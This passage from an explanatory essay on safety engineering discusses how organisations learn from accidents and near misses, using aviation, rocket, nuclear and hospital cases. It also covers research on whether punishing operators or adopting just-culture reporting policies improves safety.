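The MAX and the Shuttle illustrate opposite dangers. At Boeing, the people closest to the design knew about the ten-second reaction, but no one with authority changed the aircraft in response. The FAA had the authority but apparently not the test result. Moving all of Boeing's safety engineers to a separate building would have made them freer to object, but might have kept them from hearing about the simulator test or the later redesign.

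Safety engineers should probably sit with the designers, where they can see every change, while someone outside the programme decides their pay and promotion. They would also need a direct route to an outside authority that can demand raw test results, because a summary may leave out the result that matters. However, engineers who work together every day may become reluctant to embarrass one another, and an official who can stop a project will sometimes stop it for a false alarm.

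A formal right to stop work is of little use if people are afraid to use it. Early in the *Columbia* investigation, NASA assured the accident investigation board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. At Boeing, an FAA report five years after the first MAX crash still described employees who feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, according to HR Grapevine's *FAA finds Boeing employees lacked core safety knowledge and feared 'retaliation'* (2024).

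As with the Nimrod's outside adviser, independence did not guarantee a good decision at the FAA. It had the power to ground the MAX after the Lion Air crash but chose to wait for the software correction.

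## Learning from accidents and near misses

Boeing and the FAA suspected MCAS soon after the Lion Air crash, yet a second aircraft crashed before they corrected it. An accident makes the next one less likely only if someone reports what happened, investigators find the causes and recommend changes, an organisation makes the changes, and somebody checks that they worked. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) models these steps as a process of continuous improvement.

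### From an event to a lasting change

Nobody can hide an airliner crash, but investigators usually hear of a near miss only if someone involved reports it. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

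The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Reporting has proved harder in health care. *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety* (Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson, 2015) attributes the poor use of near misses there to a lack of reporting and the lack of a clear definition of a near miss.

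Investigators can also stop too soon, often at the last person who touched the system. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports an airline executive's account of two accidents that happened within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Investigated separately, the accidents seemed to be the result of carelessness by the pilot and the mechanics. When the airline considered them together, it found that the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

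The people who understand an accident best usually can't require the changes that would prevent another. In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. The NTSB is therefore free to criticise the FAA, but the FAA can decline its recommendations. Operators of the same aircraft may also act differently on the same knowledge. British Airways had recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but after an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made them.

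The final check is easy to skip because a useless change can seem to work until the next accident. The FAA could have tested its 2018 instruction to MAX pilots by having ordinary airline crews respond to a failed sensor in a simulator.

### Whether organisations improve after failures

American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. Other airlines improved too, but they also bought jets and better navigation equipment over those years, so the trend does not measure how much they learned from accidents. Researchers have therefore studied whether an organisation's own failures predict how well it does afterwards.

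Haunschild and Sullivan examined accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, using the formula

−Σ p ln p,

where p is each type's share of the causes. An airline whose events all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The researchers gave older events less weight.

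Airlines whose past events had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. A one standard deviation increase in the variety of causes within each event went with an expected rate 0.88 lower (22 percent), and the same increase in variety across all of an airline's events went with a rate 1.66 lower (41 percent). The number of past events mattered much less, since each additional one went with a fall of only about 1 percent. The researchers think varied causes force an airline to look beyond the pilot, as they did at the airline with the ice and the engine covers.

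Haunschild and Sullivan came close to testing "fly-fix-fly" directly. If airlines correct the causes of their accidents, an airline with many past maintenance errors should have fewer of them later. They found this pattern only in events with a single cause, which is discouraging because serious accidents usually have several.

The benefit of variety applied mainly to airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The largest carriers improved as the whole industry gained experience, whatever the mix of causes in their own past. The variety score may also partly reflect an airline's size, because an airline with only one or two recent events can hardly score high, and a single accident gives a very small airline a very high accident rate. The researchers adjusted for size and for lasting differences between airlines, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

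Rockets fail often enough to provide more data. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) concluded that launch organisations learn more from failures than from successes. They studied more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They estimated that after a year an organisation retained 89 percent of what it had learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what it had learned from a success. At those rates, it would retain about 70 percent of the lessons from a failure after three years, compared with 4 percent from a success.

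However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a serious problem with the regression commonly used in this kind of study, which predicts the next outcome from the numbers of past successes and past failures. Suppose a rocket fails at random, on average once in 100 launches. Between two failures, the count of past failures stays the same while the count of past successes climbs, and every such run ends with a failure by definition. The regression then makes past successes look dangerous and past failures look protective. In the paper's tests on 1,000 sets of random data, the regression usually produced statistically significant "learning" although there was none.

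In the same regression, American liver transplant centres appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the effect was only half as large as in random data. A better test compared each transplant with the one just before it at the same centre. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying that soon was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1 percent. This is no sign of learning, though the test covers only the next few operations and would miss a lesson that took a year to put into practice.

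*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists both the rocket study and the airline study among those with similar regressions, but does not claim to refute either. The rocket study is more vulnerable to the criticism because its main conclusion depends on comparing counts of successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study counted only the past three years, which resembles the recommended correction. Its main result concerns the variety of causes, and that result deserves more confidence than the general claim that failure makes organisations safer.

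### The cost of learning by failing

Even an organisation that does learn from failures may need a great many of them. Engineers often describe improvement with a learning curve, in which failures become rarer as experience accumulates. Suppose the total number of failures grows as the square root of operating time t:

N(t) = k√t.

The failure rate at any moment is then N(t)/(2t). If a system has 10 failures in its first 1,000 hours, its rate at that point is one failure per 200 hours. The rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many hours of operation, or 100,000 in total. By then the system will have failed 90 more times, for a total of 100, and the next tenfold reduction would take another 900 failures.

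Littlewood and Strigini discussed test data from a command and control system that behaved much like this. The curve predicts that between the 40th and 130th failures, testing time would grow 10.6-fold and the time between failures 3.25-fold. The actual figures were almost 12 and 3.7.

Better investigation can make the failure rate fall faster. If cumulative failures grow as t^0.3 instead of t^0.5, and the system again starts with 10 in 1,000 hours, the rate falls tenfold by about 27,000 hours, after 17 more failures. But the improvement still depends on failures occurring, and a major redesign may introduce new faults that start part of the process again.

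Learning from accidents is tolerable for uncrewed rockets. A failed launch destroys a rocket and a satellite, but the wreckage and transmitted data help engineers improve the next rocket. The Aerospace Corporation studied more than 800 American and European missions and found that growing experience is among the most important influences on launch success. Some of the apparent learning is selection, however. The Space Review reports that new companies' failure rate fell from 57 percent on their second launches to 33 percent on their third, partly because many of the companies that failed did not survive to try a third time.

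Nuclear reactors could not improve this way. Commercial reactors had three accidents with melted cores in their first 15,000 reactor-years. On the square-root curve, reducing the rate tenfold would require 27 more such accidents and almost 1.5 million more reactor-years. With 400 reactors, that would take more than 3,500 years. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, writes that rare accidents provide little data and are too damaging for trial and error.

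### What near misses add

Organisations can learn from near misses without suffering an accident, but only if someone recognises them as warnings. The year before *Columbia*'s last flight, foam also broke off the fuel tank of the Shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). NASA investigated very little because the mission succeeded. After *Columbia* was lost, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews. NASA could have learned much of the same lesson from the *Atlantis* flight with almost no loss.

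Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tested whether American airlines do better. Using data from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned when a near miss belonged to a recognised category known to have caused accidents before. They therefore learned least from near misses that could have revealed new dangers.

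The release gives the example of a Southwest Airlines flight that landed at Burbank, California, in March 2000 after a steep, fast approach. The aircraft ran off the end of the short runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Such "slam dunk" landings had come to seem normal because pilots had made them before without trouble.

Near misses are also hard to interpret when people do record them. One study counted how often aircraft on the ground at four airports came within three seconds of a possible collision during one month:

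| Airport | Near collisions | Interactions between aircraft | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

According to Georgetown University, near collisions were 31 percent more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but based on these counts, Atlanta's rate was about 11 percent lower. Memphis had the fewest near collisions and by far the highest rate, though five events are too few to be sure of that rate. None of the aircraft collided, so a manager could take the same numbers as evidence of danger or of skilled controllers.

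### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with it. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

There had been many warnings. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Investigators also calculated that a helicopter at the highest altitude allowed on its route could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending to one of the runways. Anyone could have worked this out without these records, using a chart and the normal angle of descent.

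The helicopter was flying too high and its crew had faulty altitude data (Bloomberg, 2026). One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. An inquiry meant mainly to assign blame might have stopped there. Shepardson reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that the NTSB instead attributed the accident to the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners, and to its failure to review data and act on recommendations to move the helicopters.

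Madsen and colleagues studied airlines, so their finding may not apply to near collisions between airliners and helicopters, even though these belong to a recognised and obviously dangerous category. The FAA had the data on these encounters and could move the helicopter route, which no airline could do.

After the crash, the FAA restricted helicopters near the airport and cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, which it later raised to 30. In May 2026 it said it had stopped letting pilots keep helicopters and airliners apart by sight near congested airports. The FAA could make these substantial changes by revising its own instructions.

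New equipment has taken longer. The NTSB wants aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the positions of nearby traffic and can sound an alert. Its simulations suggested that the jet's crew could have received an alert 59 seconds before the collision, and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The Senate unanimously passed a collision-prevention bill in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House of Representatives. The House passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, and in July the two chambers were still negotiating. The head of the FAA told Reuters that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer its direction.

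The NTSB made 50 recommendations. On 14 September 2026, it judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable", including the one on ADS-B In, according to *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026), a report for the aviation news site AVweb. Some of the FAA's refusals may be reasonable, because the NTSB was grading replies to its own proposals and, unlike the FAA, does not have to justify their cost. The refusal on ADS-B In is harder to defend, because nearly every member of Congress had voted for some version of collision-prevention technology and the FAA's head had argued against waiting for a perfect solution.

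Congress also commissioned an outside review by the National Academies, which released it on 18 November 2026, almost 22 months after the accident, when people were still making changes. According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), the reviewers found that the FAA and the Army had not done enough to identify and address recurring collision risks, and that some of the weaknesses persisted. They made 25 recommendations, including spreading flights more evenly through each hour and publishing an assessment of the airport's safety before Congress allows more flights.

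### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry missed a similar warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and someone noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that operators needed better instructions, but his warning did not reach other plants. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators there made the same mistake.

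The companies that ran the reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, partly so that each plant would learn from the others. INPO analyses reports of events and circulates the lessons. It also sends teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. The inspectors watch people work, compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere, and grade the plant. INPO cannot close a reactor, but it sends the grades to chief executives, who know how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Each company also has an interest in the others' safety, because another meltdown could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

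The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. Supporters of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) often cite this kind of improvement, but INPO was only one of many changes after the Three Mile Island accident. The nuclear regulator also tightened its rules, companies improved training, and operators gained experience with their plants. Every American company with a reactor joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. Shutdowns are also a better measure of reliability than of safety.

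Peer inspectors can overlook a hazard too. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant of the 1977 near miss, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. A stronger test of INPO would be whether plants with poor grades later had more serious events, and whether plants improved more after an inspection than similar plants still waiting for one. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which may help inspectors be frank but prevents outsiders from running that test.

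### Studying work that goes right

INPO's inspectors watch ordinary work as well as investigating events. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, made a general case for studying ordinary work in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). If an activity goes wrong once in 10,000 times, he points out, it goes right 9,999 times, so people who study only accidents ignore nearly all of the evidence. In his view, workers constantly adjust to time pressure and imperfect instructions, and the same adjustments explain both why work usually succeeds and why it sometimes fails. He calls the usual focus on failures Safety-I and the study of everyday success Safety-II.

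Investigators need to study ordinary work as well as accidents to tell whether a factor raises risk. If crews were in a hurry before 80 percent of accidents, for example, hurrying looks dangerous only if crews hurry less often on other flights.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that Safety-I is a straw man. She says that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee and prevent everything. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it concentrates on operators, while she thinks a system's ability to cope with surprises has to come from its design. She complains that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking existing practices and then advises readers to keep them. If he does want to keep them, he and Leveson mostly disagree in practice about whether studying normal work would take money and attention away from engineering.

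The landings at Burbank support parts of both arguments. Someone studying ordinary flights could have noticed the steep, fast approaches long before one ended in a street. But because those landings succeeded, an observer looking for what goes right might have credited them to skill. To see the danger, the observer would have to know how much runway a Boeing 737 needs at that speed, and such limits come from engineering analysis. Many airlines now combine the two approaches by recording data on ordinary flights and checking it against set limits.

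### Why airliners are reliable

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that airliners owe their reliability more to learning from crashes than to formal assessment. Because of the limits on testing that the 3/T bound describes, he says, engineers have to supplement tests with models and judgement, and some of their reasonable assumptions will be wrong. In 1988, for example, a large part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight. Designers had expected a crack to open a small flap that would release the air pressure safely, but many small cracks had joined together. Downer calls accidents of this kind "rational" because they can happen even when everyone has reasoned competently.

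Airliners are nevertheless extremely reliable, he argues, because manufacturers change their designs slowly, the aircraft fly an enormous number of hours, and investigators study the crashes closely. By the time a new model appears, most of the unexpected problems in its design have already occurred in earlier models. Similar calculations by a reactor's designers therefore don't show that it is as reliable as an airliner, since there are few reactors of each type and very few accidents to learn from.

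The rocket records that Benjamin and colleagues analysed fit this account. The Delta, a revision of a familiar design, had far less hidden risk than new rockets developed in haste. Leveson also attributes aviation's safety record partly to slow design change.

Safety engineers can answer that experience does not explain why new airliners are so safe from the start. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with computerised flight controls that were new to Boeing's airliners, and flew for 18 years before any passenger died in a crash. Rushby and colleagues argue that careful development could explain such a record. Standards and hazard analyses are also among the main ways that lessons from old crashes reach new designs.

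Downer could reply that the 777 was still a conventional twin-engined airliner, and that Airbus had already put computerised controls into service. Components with little history in airliners are therefore a better test. Boeing used large lithium-ion batteries in its 787 and estimated that they would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two failed within ten days, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. The estimate implied about a 1 percent chance of even one such event by then.

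This supports Downer's view that assessment is least reliable where experience is missing. But the battery is well known because it failed, and the 787's largely composite fuselage, also a major novelty for an airliner, had no comparable early failure. Nobody died in the battery incidents. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft, so that a fire would do little harm even if engineers never found its cause.

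## Blaming and punishing operators

The Boeing 787 returned to service without anyone deciding who was to blame for its battery problems. After most accidents, though, people want to assign blame, and they often blame whoever last operated the controls.

There are serious arguments for blaming and punishing operators. GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators that reviewed the arguments in 2004, quotes the American Law Institute's view that the prospect of conviction gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". Sanctions also remove people unfit for dangerous work, such as a pilot who keeps drinking before flights. The families of the dead can reasonably demand that someone answer for what happened. A blanket amnesty would lack credibility with the many employees who make an effort to follow the rules.

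### Conduct that a threat can change

Suppose a railway station worker has to check the platform edge before she signals a train to leave. If she means to press "hold" but presses "depart", she has made a slip. If she looks at a monitor showing a different, empty platform and sends the train off, she has made a mistake, because she did what she intended but acted on a false belief. If she skips the check because the train is late, she has committed a violation.

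A threat of punishment can directly deter only the violation, since in the other two cases the operator does not know that anything is wrong. It might still help indirectly, for example by making her sleep properly before a shift. The American Law Institute's argument depends on such indirect effects. The legal scholars Paul Robinson and Jane Grall replied in 1983 that someone who is unaware of a risk arguably neither deserves blame nor can be deterred.

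There are also different kinds of violation. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked with Shell on safety, observed that people commit most violations out of a desire to please. GAIN Working Group E describes "yellow light" rules, which managers expect staff to break but enforce after an accident. If the railway praises punctual departures every day but punishes a skipped check once in ten years, skipping the check to leave on time is almost always the sensible choice for staff.

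### Evidence from drivers

The best evidence that sanctions work comes from roads, where speeding and drink-driving are mostly choices and crashes are frequent enough to measure changes in their number. José Castillo-Manzano and Mercedes Castro-Nuño pooled studies of penalty-point systems from many countries in 2012. Crashes, injuries and deaths fell by 15 to 20 percent after a system began, but the effect wore off in less than 18 months. They concluded that governments also needed to increase policing.

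In 2003, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues studied drivers in Ontario. A driver's risk of a fatal crash was about 35 percent lower in the month after a traffic conviction than in a comparable month without one. The benefit was considerably smaller by the second month and no longer detectable after three or four. Because the researchers compared each driver with the same driver at another time, lasting differences between careful and careless people cannot explain the result, though some drivers may have driven less after being convicted.

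These effects are large by the standards of safety research, and they fade as one would expect if drivers gradually learn how seldom the police catch anyone. Visible enforcement helps; a 2009 meta-analysis by Alena Erke and colleagues estimated that drink-driving checkpoints reduce alcohol-related crashes by at least 17 percent.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a cockpit or a control room. Testing pilots for alcohol closely resembles the checkpoints. But a pilot whose mistake would kill everyone on board already has a stronger incentive to avoid it than any court could add. Air traffic controllers and plant managers usually survive their accidents, so sanctions could influence them more, if the conduct was a choice.

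### Why inquiries stop at the operator

In June 1972 a cargo door came open on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables beneath it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had worried about this and taught himself to steer with the engines, and he landed safely. The door could look properly shut from outside when it was not, and the cockpit warning could fail. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, still blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and decided it only needed to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a fully loaded Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died. The company blamed the ground crew again, but this time the FAA ordered changes to every DC-10.

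Leveson, who tells this story, thinks investigators stop at operators partly because they reconstruct accidents by working back along a chain of events. An operator's action is an event, but a design flaw doesn't occur at a particular moment just before the crash, so the chain tends to end at the operator. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, adds that even engineers who want a blame-free report struggle with methods that require direct technical causes and make individuals look culpable.

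After a leak at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal killed at least 2,000 people in December 1984, both the company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without a safety disc in place to keep water away from a tank of toxic chemical. (The company's lawyers later argued that it was sabotage.) Dismissing the worker would not have fixed the maintenance and management problems behind the accident. Inserting the disc was the maintenance department's job, and its instructions for the task did not mention one. The company had abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the work. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration to save money and raised the alarm temperature from 11 to 20 degrees. A similar leak had occurred the year before.

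Investigators can also nearly always find a broken rule. Studies have repeatedly found that operators, including those in nuclear plants, modify written instructions to cope with workload and time pressure. Usually nobody objects to these changes, but after an accident they look like the cause.

Hindsight bias adds to the tendency to blame operators, because people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was and how easily others could have foreseen it. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues tested a related bias by asking 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where a patient had been injured. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with the rest of the case unchanged. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was described as permanent. The reviewers were judging work in their own speciality,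 and no families or newspapers were pressing them to blame someone.

### What a figure for human error means

Leveson cites common claims that pilot error causes 70 to 80 percent of aircraft accidents and that unsafe acts by workers cause 85 percent of accidents at work. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made an early version of this claim in 1931, when he attributed 88 percent of industrial accidents to unsafe acts, 10 percent to unsafe conditions and 2 percent to neither. His figures add up to 100 because he gave each accident a single cause. If a hurrying worker slipped on an oily floor, he had to classify the cause as either an unsafe act or an unsafe condition.

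Later figures often include accidents in which human error was only a contributing factor. *Classification and reduction of pilot error* calls human error "a primary or contributing factor" in about two-thirds of commercial aviation accidents. NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) found that investigators had cited the crew's actions as causal or contributing in most fatal airline accidents. It also recognised that deficiencies elsewhere in aviation can affect how crews perform. An accident counted this way can also count under design, weather and management, so the shares can total far more than 100 percent. A two-thirds share for pilots therefore doesn't mean that other factors played a part in only one-third of accidents.

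Neither kind of figure includes the accidents that operators prevent. Suppose equipment faults cause 1,000 emergencies a year at an airline, and crews handle 990 of them but respond badly to the other ten, which end in crashes. Investigators could truthfully report human error in 100 percent of crashes. If the airline replaced the crews with a computer that handled 980 emergencies, the number of crashes would double to 20, and none would involve pilot error.

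The percentages of accidents blamed on operators are probably inflated, since Leveson reports that the less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to attribute it to the operator. A high percentage can reasonably mean that in many accidents a different human action at a late stage would have prevented the loss. That is a good reason to study why people act as they do at that stage, but the percentage is not an estimate of how many accidents disciplining operators would prevent.

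### Confusing cockpit controls

During the Second World War, US Army Air Forces pilots repeatedly landed safely and then retracted the wheels instead of the flaps, dropping the aircraft onto its belly. In 1943 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis began interviewing pilots who had crashed B-17 and B-25 bombers, according to UX Magazine's *Pilot Error Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come*. In those bombers, the wheel and flap controls were similar and next to each other. Pilots of the C-47 transport, where the two controls were apart and worked differently, did not have the problem. This comparison is stronger evidence than the interviews that the control design caused the accidents, because there was no reason to think bomber pilots were more careless than C-47 pilots.

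The remedy was to put a small rubber wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control, so pilots could tell them apart by touch. Stanley Roscoe, another aviation psychologist, later wrote that pilots of the modified aircraft stopped making the mistake. He gave no counts, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but American rules for airliners still require knobs of these shapes.

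Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied the problem more widely, analysing 460 errors in operating aircraft controls in 1947. They had collected these through interviews and written reports (The Mobility Forum, *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, 2022). About half were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control. Many of these were easy to understand, because the order of the levers differed between aircraft. From left to right, a B-25 had throttle, propeller and fuel mixture, a C-47 had propeller, throttle and mixture, and a C-82 had mixture, throttle and propeller. A pilot who moved between them had to unlearn a habit each time. A companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), analysed 270 errors in reading instruments.

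The two researchers had no record of how often pilots used each control correctly, so their counts can't be turned into error rates. Pilots who died alone from an error also could not describe it. But a list of errors is enough for an engineer to find a confusing pair of levers, change them and test the change. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, Fitts (1947) wrote that psychologists had concentrated on selecting and training men to use existing equipment. His laboratory tested which knob shapes people could distinguish by touch.

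At least one newspaper drew a different lesson from the finding about wrong controls, reporting it under the headline *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes* in an article about new ways to perfect pilots' technique.

### Punishment and reporting

Fitts and Jones needed pilots to admit their mistakes. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found how much such admissions can vary. Across eight hospital units, she found more detected drug errors where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly. She had expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors.

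CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the hospital units with the most recorded errors had more than ten times as many as those with the fewest. Edmondson sent a second researcher, who did not know her findings, to observe and interview the staff. In the two units with the most recorded errors, nurses described mistakes as natural and normal to document. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse in one of the more punitive units said she was "made to feel like a two-year-old" after making a mistake.

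Edmondson concluded that the number of recorded errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. A unit that makes 20 errors and reports 80 percent of them records 16, while a unit that makes 40 and reports 10 percent records four. A manager who trusts those records will praise the unit that made more errors. Her study gives strong reason to distrust such records, but weaker evidence that openness protects patients. It covered only eight units, and those with sicker patients may give more drugs and so have more chances to make errors.

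In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that controllers then filed half as many incident reports. It seems unlikely that the number of incidents also halved. However, Flight International quotes a Eurocontrol official who had not seen a similar fall in reports across Europe.

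In 1997, freedom of information rules required Denmark's aviation regulator to disclose the contents of incident reports, and by 1998 the number of reports was half that of 1996, according to a 2007 presentation by Henning Christensen of the Danish Civil Aviation Administration. In 2001 parliament made reporting confidential and gave people who reported incidents immunity from punishment. GAIN Working Group E repeats a claim by Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, that its reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change.

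The higher number agrees with the government's figures. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24 percent of them, or roughly 870, from air traffic control. The figure of 15 comes only from Naviair, and a sixtyfold rise overstates the effect of immunity, because the new law also introduced a separate category for air traffic reports. Pilots, who already had a reporting form, filed a little over 75 percent more reports.

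Even that increase has more than one possible cause, because the law that ended punishment for reported mistakes also made reporting compulsory and introduced a fine for staying silent. Denmark's approach was therefore less clear-cut than "you can learn or you can blame", as Tom Laursen tells investigators in *How to set up a reporting system*, a presentation for a UN aviation workshop in June 2026.

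Christensen gives one case in which reporting may have made flying safer, though more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reports showed that private aircraft were entering runways without permission, mostly at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002. It counted 23 incursions that year, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and nine in 2006. The early rise could reflect better reporting and the later fall fewer incursions, but reported counts can't confirm either. Counting incursions with ground radar or cameras would have avoided this problem.

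### Where just culture draws the line

A just culture is a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes and keeps sanctions for recklessness or intent. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, distinguished four kinds of conduct in 2001. Applied to the station worker, they might look like this:

| Conduct | What she does | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Presses the wrong button | Change the buttons |
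| Negligence | Fails to notice that the monitor shows another platform, as a careful colleague would have | Retrain her, and label the monitor |
| Recklessness | Skips the check although she knows people have been caught in the gap | Discipline her |
| Intentional harm | Sends the train off knowing that someone is there | Dismiss and prosecute her |

Under this standard, operators can be punished for recklessness but not for negligence, and the difference is whether the operator knew about the risk. This is stricter on managers than it sounds, because they have to find out what the operator knew instead of starting from how bad the outcome was. It is also more lenient on operators than many courts are, since courts can punish gross negligence or award damages for ordinary negligence.

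James Reason, a British psychologist, proposed a *substitution test* for doubtful cases, in which colleagues with similar training and experience are asked whether they might have done the same in the circumstances. If so, blame is probably inappropriate. NASA researchers did something similar when they re-examined 19 airline accidents. According to Flight Safety Foundation, they judged that almost all experienced pilots who knew only what those crews knew would have been vulnerable to similar errors. Caplan's experiment suggests improving the test by giving colleagues the facts as they stood at the time without telling them the outcome.

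Reason also asked whether the person had a history of unsafe acts, but managers need to allow for luck when they judge that history. Among 1,000 equally careful controllers who average one recorded mistake a year, about 19 will have four or more in any given year by chance, so replacing those 19 would not improve safety. A history is more informative if it continues over several years, or if colleagues doing the same task make far fewer errors.

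An important difference between Danish law and Marx's scheme is that immunity in Denmark depends partly on the outcome. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), reporters have immunity only if they report within 72 hours and the event was not an accident, and sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse are excluded. A controller who mistakenly puts two aircraft on a collision course and reports it in time is therefore immune if they miss but not if they collide, although the conduct is the same. Most parliaments would struggle to promise immunity after a collision, but the exception is hard to reconcile with judging people by what they knew.

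Immunity also does not guarantee that a reporter keeps their job. Naviair's investigators may give a controller's name to management if the report reveals a lack of competence, and the employer can then require retraining or withdraw the controller's certification. Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, describes extra training in its guidance *Just culture* as a safety measure and not a penalty, but an employee who loses a certificate may still feel punished. In interviews with 13 European airline captains, Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) found broad support for just culture but concluded that it had not yet realised its potential for reporting.

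Who decides whether an operator should be punished matters as much as the standard they apply. Within a company, GAIN Working Group E suggests giving the decision to a team from safety, operations, management and personnel, and recommends keeping the people who analyse reports separate from those who can discipline. A company's decision doesn't bind prosecutors, who rarely know what is normal in a control tower. HindSight (2023), a European air traffic safety magazine, describes a course that trains pilots and controllers to advise prosecutors on whether a case needs a criminal investigation. Professional associations nominate the participants, and people from 36 countries had attended by 2023.

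## What accident records and trials show

Employers can try to reduce accidents by disciplining staff, training them or changing their equipment. Ordinary workplaces provide the best evidence on which approach is effective, because injuries there are frequent and many employers do similar work. Nobody can run a trial on whole fleets of submarines or airliners, and it is harder to rule out other explanations for changes in their accident records.

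### Changing equipment or changing behaviour

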